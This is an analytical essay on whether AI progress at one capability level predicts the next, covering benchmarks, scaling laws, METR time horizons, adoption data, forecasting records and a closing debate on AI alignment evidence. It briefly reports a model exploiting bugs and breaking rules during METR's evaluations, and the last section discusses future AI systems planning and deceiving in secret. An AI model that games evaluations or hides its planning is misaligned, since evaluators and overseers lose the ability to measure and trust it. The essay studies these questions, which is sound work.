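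GPT-5 was also poorly received because many people used only the fast version, which doesn't reason at length, and some missed the personality of GPT-4o. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that progress looks slower if we compare each year's cheap, fast models than if we compare the slow, expensive ones. OpenAI also seems to have used less computing power to train GPT-5 than people assumed from its name. If so, Marcus was drawing conclusions about scale from a model that wasn't a test of it.

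Capability kept rising after progress seemed to stall. By September 2026, Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra was 167, 17 points higher than GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, and Astra later scored 97.6%.

The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But those errors can't explain the whole rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model could have scored 58%, so the models scored 5% mostly because they were bad at the problems. Epoch AI has since declared Tier 4 saturated, so flat scores on it from now on won't be evidence that progress has stalled.

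In August 2025, people were probably right to say that GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, but that was a claim about one level of capability. The broader claim that frontier models had stopped improving turned out to be wrong within four months, judging by ARC-AGI-2.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up since then. The ECI has risen by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the usual 14. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The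 acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR qualifies its own result by warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

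The starting point matters a lot in such comparisons. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's estimates of how its growth rate changed in early 2026. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4. A sceptic could likewise find a stall by starting just after a big jump. Short pauses are also hard to detect. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4, for example, is about five points wide, which is about four months of progress at the usual pace.

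### Measures that have barely moved

Results that stay flat while several better models come out are harder to dismiss than one disappointing release, because no one can object that the models were all at the same level. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives an example from inside OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that results in July 2026 were little different from those for the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, the best models reached 80% on tasks of about three hours.

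The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes them more favourably. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. These rates may include tasks that people helped with, so they could rise even if unaided success stayed flat. OpenAI says that agents still need a lot of steering, and that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

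The tasks were also changing. OpenAI's researchers handed over longer and more demanding work as the year went on. If a typical 15-minute task in July was harder than one in January, a constant success rate would hide some improvement. And OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, leaving out those where it was unsure. I doubt that any of this could turn 15 minutes into three hours, but it could easily make a rising line look flat. — 

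 Naam himself says that the comparison with METR's tasks isn't like for like.

WeirdML is a milder case. Epoch AI found that scores on it kept rising after reasoning models appeared, but no faster than before. Labs haven't been training models to work under its limits of five attempts per problem and no outside tools. Only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to see. Still, the tests on which progress did speed up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower than the headline scores suggest.

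Sceptics can also accept that scores are rising but argue that progress is getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. On this view, scores could keep rising smoothly until the labs can no longer afford the next step, so rising scores would be as poor a guide to the next level as flat ones.

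Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, expects the flat lines in AI research to turn upwards. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by late 2026, according to OpenAI, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in that persistence and extensive knowledge can lead to many easy discoveries. The comparison fits some parts of research better than others, because a computer can quickly check a proof or whether a program runs faster, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing. OpenAI reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of its researchers' use of agents.

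### When a product is good enough

A use, like a test, can have a ceiling above which smarter models make little difference. Amodei told Patel that any product suits a certain range of model capabilities, and that making a chatbot smarter already doesn't help the average consumer much. He said this was a fact about that product and didn't show that models were good enough for the economy as a whole. Altman made a similar remark about ordinary chat around the time of GPT-5's release.

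Suppose a chatbot already answers 95% of someone's questions well. If the next model raises this to 99%, the user gets four more good answers in every hundred and may not notice. Now suppose an agent has to get 20 independent steps right to finish a job and can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of its jobs, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The same improvement that the chatbot's user may not notice more than doubles the number of jobs the agent finishes.

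Sales figures fit this account. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom only 50 million, or 5.6%, were paying subscribers. He thinks the labs have found their paying market in agents that write code and do other work. But people may decline to pay because the free version is good enough, because they rarely pay for software, or because the paid version still can't do what they want. Only the first explanation supports Amodei. His company sells mainly to businesses and gains if investors think the limits of chat don't matter.

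A blind trial would be better evidence. Researchers could give chatbot users and coding-agent users either last year's model or this year's, without telling them which. If Amodei is right, chatbot users should hardly notice the difference, while coding-agent users should finish more work with the newer model. He would be wrong about chatbots if people using the newer one came back more often or began to trust it with harder questions. If neither group benefited, the stall would not be limited to chatbots, and the claim that models are already good enough would be more plausible.

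Researchers have run something like the second half of this trial, though they compared AI tools with no AI tools. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a July 2025 METR study by Becker and colleagues. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%.

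This result describes one level of capability, that of the tools available in early 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log remarked at the time that Claude 4 might or might not be different. The programmers' mistake about their own speed may apply better to later models, since it is a fact about people. Anthropic's employees told METR in late 2026 that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

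Optimists have also inferred too much from a capability level. Patel recalled Amodei's 2023 prediction that within three years, people would find it hard to tell a model from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks this came true, but he had expected such a model to automate much of white-collar work, and it didn't. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't teach it to do better as he could teach an employee. If he is right that the problem is this inability to learn on the job, a model that is better in every other way would still disappoint him, while one that could learn might suddenly be very useful.

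Researchers have found it difficult to measure what is missing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI systems run simulated vending machines, organise live events or manage a real café. It lists the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

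By mid-2026, models were solving open mathematical problems, but Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* observed that people still lived much as before, driving to work, sitting in front of computers and collecting their pay. Long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than ten years earlier. A common explanation is slow diffusion, meaning that organisations take years to make use of a new technology.

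Patel calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse for what models can't do. He argues that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It can read the company's entire message history in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. A company can't be sure how good a new hire will be, but it can make as many copies as it likes of a model it has already tested. Yet companies go to the trouble of hiring people and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If AI could do the same work, companies should adopt it faster than they hire people. They aren't adopting it that fast, so Patel infers that it can't do the work.

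Amodei replied that diffusion is fast but not instant. His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which any programmer can set up easily. Start-ups adopted it many months before large companies, which had to get legal approval, check security and explain the cost to several layers of management. Both groups could buy the same model, so a difference in the model's abilities can't explain the delay, although large companies may also have older and messier software, on which the model does less well. Amodei also agreed with Patel that AI had not yet reached the level of a "country of geniuses".

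Mowshowitz sides with Amodei and proposes a thought experiment in which labs stop building new models today. If missing abilities were the only obstacle, people would already be doing nearly everything they could with the existing models, and use would stop growing. Mowshowitz expects use to grow a great deal, because most people have barely begun to use what is available. This seems right, but it shows only that diffusion is one of the obstacles. Use could keep growing for years after such a pause and still fall far short of what a more capable model would bring about.

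The dispute affects how much we can learn about later models from a weak economic effect. If Patel is right, the effect is weak because existing models lack something, so we can infer little about a model that has it. If Amodei and Mowshowitz are right, some of the delay comes from lawyers, managers and habits, which will still be there when the next model arrives. Although Patel is more sceptical than they are about how soon AI will transform the economy, his explanation gives us less reason to expect slow adoption of a model that can do the work.

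### What firms have done so far

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). The question was the same both times, which matters because a change of wording can move the answer by several points. At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI. But the figure counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed a whole department's work to agents, so it could miss most of the effect of a better model.

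McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* surveys companies about their results. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

This looks like a stall in economic effect, and it lasted through a year of rapid gains in test scores. However, the question was whether AI had any effect on profit, so a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would be counted the same way in both years. Competition may also keep the gains out of profits, and more capable models wouldn't change that. If every firm in an industry uses the same models to cut costs, they may all end up charging less, which would pass the benefit to their customers.

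Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was, if AI had made programmers so much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since compared how much code developers write with how much software they release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

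A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned, shows how this can happen. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases increase by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s+s/k}$$

Suppose 180% more coding activity means coding 2.8 times as fast. A 30% rise in releases would then imply that coding was about 36% of the work. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest effect in the study and more code isn't the same as faster coding. On these assumptions, even if a later model wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by just 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. A model that also cut that remaining work by a little over a fifth could double the original number of releases.

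Whether the next model will do this depends on what work remains. A more capable model could plausibly take over testing, reviewing code and adapting old programs, which are all intellectual work. It might also remove obstacles in other jobs. Amodei thinks deployment is being held back because models can't yet use ordinary computer programs reliably, and he recalled that scores on one test of this rose from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. For bottlenecks like these, "that was a weaker model" is a good reply to anyone who cites today's economic data.

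Saying that later models will be better is a poor reply when the delay lies outside the model. People have only so many hours to use the software they download, so better programs may mostly replace other programs. In Garicano and Saa-Requejo's tax example, officials will still have to justify their decisions in law. Amodei himself estimated that distributing COVID vaccines took a year and a half, and pointed out that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

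Medicine also shows that one delay can have both kinds of cause. A more capable model can't make patients in a clinical trial get better or worse any faster. But as Patel noted, most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. If the model proposed better drugs, each trial might take just as long, but far fewer would fail. The number of new medicines could then rise several-fold, though anyone measuring only the length of a trial would see no progress.

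## How well have results at one level predicted the next?

The people who thought in 2024 that AI progress was hitting a wall were mostly extending a trend by eye. Researchers have also tested extrapolation more carefully, by using weaker models to predict a stronger model's results and then checking the predictions. If the level-relative objection were always sound, these predictions would fail. Some stayed accurate across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, while others were badly wrong within a few months. Their accuracy depended largely on what people were trying to predict.

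### Training loss

The most predictable quantity is a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, its loss is the average of −ln(p), so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, fitted this one to more than 400 models:

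$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the law gives

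$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.084+0.163\approx1.94$$

A model with this loss does as well as one that gives the right token a 14% chance every time.

The error in such a forecast grows as it extrapolates further. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the DeepMind paper and got a floor of 1.82. For a model of Chinchilla's size, their version gives a loss of about 1.97, only 0.04 higher than the original. As models get larger, the two forecasts approach their floors, which are 0.13 apart.

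OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This is the longest successful extrapolation in this section, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the details of GPT-4's training.

A scaling law assumes that the training method stays much the same, and it doesn't predict when a lab will train a larger model, so loss is much harder to predict by date. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of its models on a fixed set of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156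 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed five years, until 2028, to get from 0.91 to 0.8, but it took less than four. The scaling law could still be right about these models if OpenAI began to use much more computing power, but anyone who extended the earlier trend by date would have predicted too slow a fall.

Some of the acceleration could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, possibly without correcting for the change. According to the essay, these problems probably don't explain the acceleration.

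It also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. ECI scores rose steeply in that time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025.

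### Sudden jumps in ability

Even when we can predict a model's loss, we may not know what the model will be able to do. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. The level-relative objection would be right about such abilities almost by definition.

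Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on all ten steps |
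|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy on each step rises by ten points from one model to the next. But on a test of 100 ten-step problems, the first two models would probably score zero or close to it, and the last would solve about 35. Extending only the first three models' ten-step scores in a straight line would give a forecast of 5% for the fourth model, which is half the true figure, and 7% for the fifth, which is one-fifth of the true figure. Extending the accuracy on each step would give exactly the right forecast for both.

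So results from the first models did contain evidence about the last one, although the usual score didn't show it. The jump in that score still matters to a customer who needs all ten steps done correctly. Forecasters also have to know which smoother quantity to measure. That is easy in an invented example but harder for a task such as legal research.

OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs from the results of models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It tracked the average logarithm of how often models succeeded, which changes more smoothly than the raw share of problems solved. The predictions were good for most of the problems, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a gap in computing power ten times as large.

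### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in 2022 and 2023, offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won awards. In one, a model has to end a famous saying with an unusual word, but larger models more often gave the famous ending, presumably because they had memorised it better. In another, called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by whether it paid off.

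In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested models trained with up to five times as much computing power on the 11 tasks. As models grew, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose on one, and kept falling on four. A straight extrapolation from the earlier results would have predicted worse scores on all 11. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 also did well on hindsight neglect, where scores had previously fallen as models grew.

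Wei and colleagues suggested that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task alongside the real one. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models score lower because they have become capable enough to do the distracting one, and large models learn to ignore it.

Someone who objected in 2022 that the decline applied only to models of that size would have been right about seven of the 11 tasks and wrong about four, at least up to the largest model tested. But nobody could have told from the scores alone on which seven tasks the decline would reverse.

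### Newer ways to predict scores

Researchers have since looked for general rules that link benchmark scores to loss or computing power, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that in the best case, scores follow a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss, but that they sometimes fall as models grow. It also reports that such laws are hard to reproduce because they depend on details like the training setup and fitting method. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably, and that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in ability. It adds that nobody had tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, the kind of reasoning where much of the recent progress has occurred.

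Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without using the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a single equation, because some scores rise with scale, some level off and some fall. The network is trained to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

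The method's error of two points is small, and it also works on families of models that it wasn't trained on. But it needs the early part of the curve it extends, which doesn't exist for a model that nobody has started to train. Forecasters who want to know about the next capability level are usually trying to predict such a model.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with a different problem, learning from models that score zero, by giving them hints. With enough hints, even a weak model gets some problems right, and its accuracy changes smoothly with the amount of hinting. The researchers fit a single equation, L(C, H), to the results, where C is the scale of the model and H is the level of hinting. To predict how a larger model will do without hints, they put in its scale and set H to zero.

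Suppose three models of increasing size all score zero without help, but score 10%, 25% and 50% when they see half the solution. The hinted scores show that the larger models are closer to solving the problem unaided. Using those scores to predict when a model will succeed without hints assumes that hints and scale will keep substituting for each other in the same way. If solving the problem unaided takes something that no hint given to the smaller models can replace, such as noticing which approach to try, the forecast could be too high.

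### METR's time horizon

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task, usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times. METR (2026) then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h-\log t]\big)$$

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, and σ is the S-shaped curve used for the ECI. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the results. If t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

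A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and estimated the horizons again. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. The horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one, so forecasts depend heavily on which rate we extend.

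In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had been penalising steep curves. The penalty made all the fits slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons double about eight times in two years. A 20% cut at the end removes about a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time only to about 93 days, too little to explain the acceleration.

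The more serious problem was that the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrained the curve for those models. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the tasks that anyone can look up. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had made the curve shallower, so that it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

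METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Cheating has also made measurements less reliable. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks and described capabilities in the title as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

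We can use this to check the two older trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and OpenAI released Astra some 280 days later. The long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days, would give Astra a horizon of about 13 hours, and the recent trend, a doubling every 89 days, would give it about 44. A working week is around 40 hours, so the long-run trend was too low by a factor of about three and the recent trend was roughly right. The comparison is loose, because METR changed the tasks and Faisal doesn't give an exact figure. The horizon seems to have kept growing exponentially, at a faster rate from about 2024, and in early 2026 it became too long for METR's existing tasks to measure.

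### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, so even if the trend continues, it may not hold for other kinds of work. METR's November report also covered work that requires judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models did worse on it. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

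*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies, and that the gap is growing. Its evidence is how OpenAI and Google use their own models. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

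We can use these figures for a crude version of METR's calculation. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research rose from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October. It doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, so the growth rate carried over to real research fairly well. The length of the horizon did not carry over, since in October it was only about an eighteenth of a working week.

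The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. It hardly moved because success also began to fall off more slowly as tasks got longer. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, and 15 minutes is well outside the range they cover. Still, the result is close to Naam's earlier estimate of about 15 minutes. Critics who look at 80% reliability and optimists who look at 50% can therefore both describe the same agents correctly. The 80% figure matters more to a company unless it can check the work and throw away the failures, in which case the 50% figure does.

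### The record of human forecasters

Human forecasters can use all of these trends and also consider factors that the curves leave out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, whose participants included experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Some of the questions were about AI, and the institute compared the answers with what had happened by mid-2025.

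The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the year's notable developments. The panel also predicted scores on three benchmarks. The superforecasters gave a 7% to 20% chance that models would do as well as they did, and the experts 21% to 44%. The average across all four questions was about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts.

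Both groups underestimated progress every time, but this is closer to one mistake than to four, because anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 would have been too low on all of these questions. The superforecasters' good record in other subjects didn't help them here, and may have hurt if it came from subjects where predicting slow change is usually right.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more precise forecast in January 2026, when she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100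 hours.

By November, the best public estimate of the time horizon was about a working week, at the top of her January range. If the horizon was 40 hours when Astra came out in September and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 to 90 hours by the end of December. In that case, her first forecast would be too low by a factor of three or four, and her second might be slightly too high. She had good reason to be cautious about the new measurement, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

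Long-range forecasts have changed a great deal, and nobody can score them yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. The two questions are similar enough that a 69-year gap is hard to defend, and part of it probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also complain that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose predictions deserve trust. Those that have resolved are mostly about test scores a few years ahead, and forecasters who did well on them could still be wrong about dates decades away.

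## When does "future AI will be different" become a way of ignoring evidence?

Forecasters can usually check a prediction about a test score within a year or two. It is much harder to check whether AI systems far more capable than today's will stay under human control. Many people who fear they won't are not reassured by the good behaviour of existing models, because they expect the dangerous ones to be different. This is the level-relative objection again, which people have debated most fully in AI safety.

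### The case that today's models are almost no evidence

Thane Ruthenis defends an unusually strong version of the objection in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can understand the world and act in it as flexibly as a person can. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Ruthenis was answering people who had studied language models, found no sign of secret plotting, and concluded that older fears about AI were exaggerated. The argument accepts their findings but not their conclusion:

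1. The older fears concern systems that work out how their actions will affect the world, choose the actions that best serve their goals, and can hide this planning from people.
2. Studies of language models suggest that they don't do this.
3. A system that can't do this isn't generally intelligent, so what makes language models safe also limits what they can achieve.
4. AI labs want to remove that limit, and sooner or later they will find a method that does.
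5. The resulting systems will be able to plot in secret, so the good behaviour of language models is almost no evidence about them.

People usually leave premises like step 3 out of the level-relative objection. Step 3 identifies a difference between existing models and AGI that matters to the outcome, namely a difference in the ability to plan in secret.

Ruthenis thinks the word "AI" makes current and future systems seem more alike than they are. Studying the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from around 2000 wouldn't help anyone understand how a language model works, although people call both AI. Studying gorillas' brains wouldn't help much in a debate with humans about moral philosophy either.

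Ruthenis draws evidence from humans, the only general intelligences anyone has observed. Cleverer people tend to be better at getting what they want and at deceiving others, and groups whose values differ only slightly have often been bitter enemies. An AI that was cleverer than us and had slightly different values might therefore be able and willing to act against us.

Ruthenis also describes a mistake a developer could make. The developer correctly concludes that language models are safe, and later changes the design to get around some limitation. The change also removes the property that made the models safe, but the developer sees the new system as a slightly modified language model and doesn't check again. Doctors made a similar mistake when they gave benoxaprofen to elderly patients, although researchers had tested it only on younger adults. Ruthenis's warning is useful even to someone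 who rejects the rest of the argument.

### Objections to the argument

Several commenters on the essay doubted step 3. A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass, and nobody can easily tell what happens inside it. One commenter saw about a 15% chance that AI systems would automate research and development while still unable to do any serious planning within a single forward pass. Such systems would have to plan in written text, where people could watch them. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, partly because models can solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning. If so, a very capable AI could resemble today's models in the respect that matters most for safety. But a third pointed out that labs were not on course to ensure that the written reasoning matches what a model is actually doing.

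Other commenters thought "nearly no data" was an exaggeration. One accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems, but thought researchers could still learn a lot from careful experiments on "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a bad trait in order to study it. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

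Another critic asked readers to imagine that people fear an invasion by intelligent aliens. Scientists capture an animal from the aliens' planet, about as clever as a chimpanzee, and get it to summarise novels and follow instructions. The critic argued that this would be good news, because the animal could have been much harder to control, though it wouldn't prove that the aliens were harmless. Ruthenis replied with a story about a pre-industrial tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a nearby technological civilisation. The puppy grows up to be loyal, but its loyalty is no evidence about whether the civilisation plans to wipe out the tribe for its land.

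The critic answered that the tribe already knows a lot about how other humans think, so the puppy adds nothing, but that we know so little about future AI that even a weak clue is worth having. The critic rated the evidence from language models at between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. That would raise a 50% chance that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning to between 60% and 67%.

The better comparison depends on how labs build AGI. The tribe can't learn about a government's plans from a puppy's loyalty, because the two have unrelated causes. Language models and AGI might share a cause, because labs might build AGI by extending the training methods they use now. If they do, the captured animal is the better comparison, but if AGI needs an entirely new method, the puppy is better.

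Ruthenis's own evidence has the same weakness. One commenter said we could equally well generalise from the fact that humans mostly care about other humans and haven't destroyed the world. To know which human traits an AGI would share, we would need to know what causes them and whether the same causes operate in AGI, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

A later reviewer of the essay gave a better reason to discount the good behaviour of existing models. The theories that predict a catastrophe from very capable AI also predict roughly the behaviour we see now, because no existing system is in the situation where the danger is supposed to arise. If both the optimists' and the pessimists' theories predict an observation, it isn't evidence for one over the other. This reason is stronger if the pessimists made their prediction beforehand, since it is easy to make a theory fit results that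 are already known.

### Experiments on mice

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky contrasted AI safety with car safety. Engineers can crash a test car and get a good idea of what would happen in a real accident. But AI researchers want to know how to stop very capable systems from deceiving people, and when Karnofsky wrote, hardly any existing system seemed capable of deception. He compared this to studying human medicine by experimenting only on mice, and called it the lab mice problem. He thought such research was useful, "but only up to a point".

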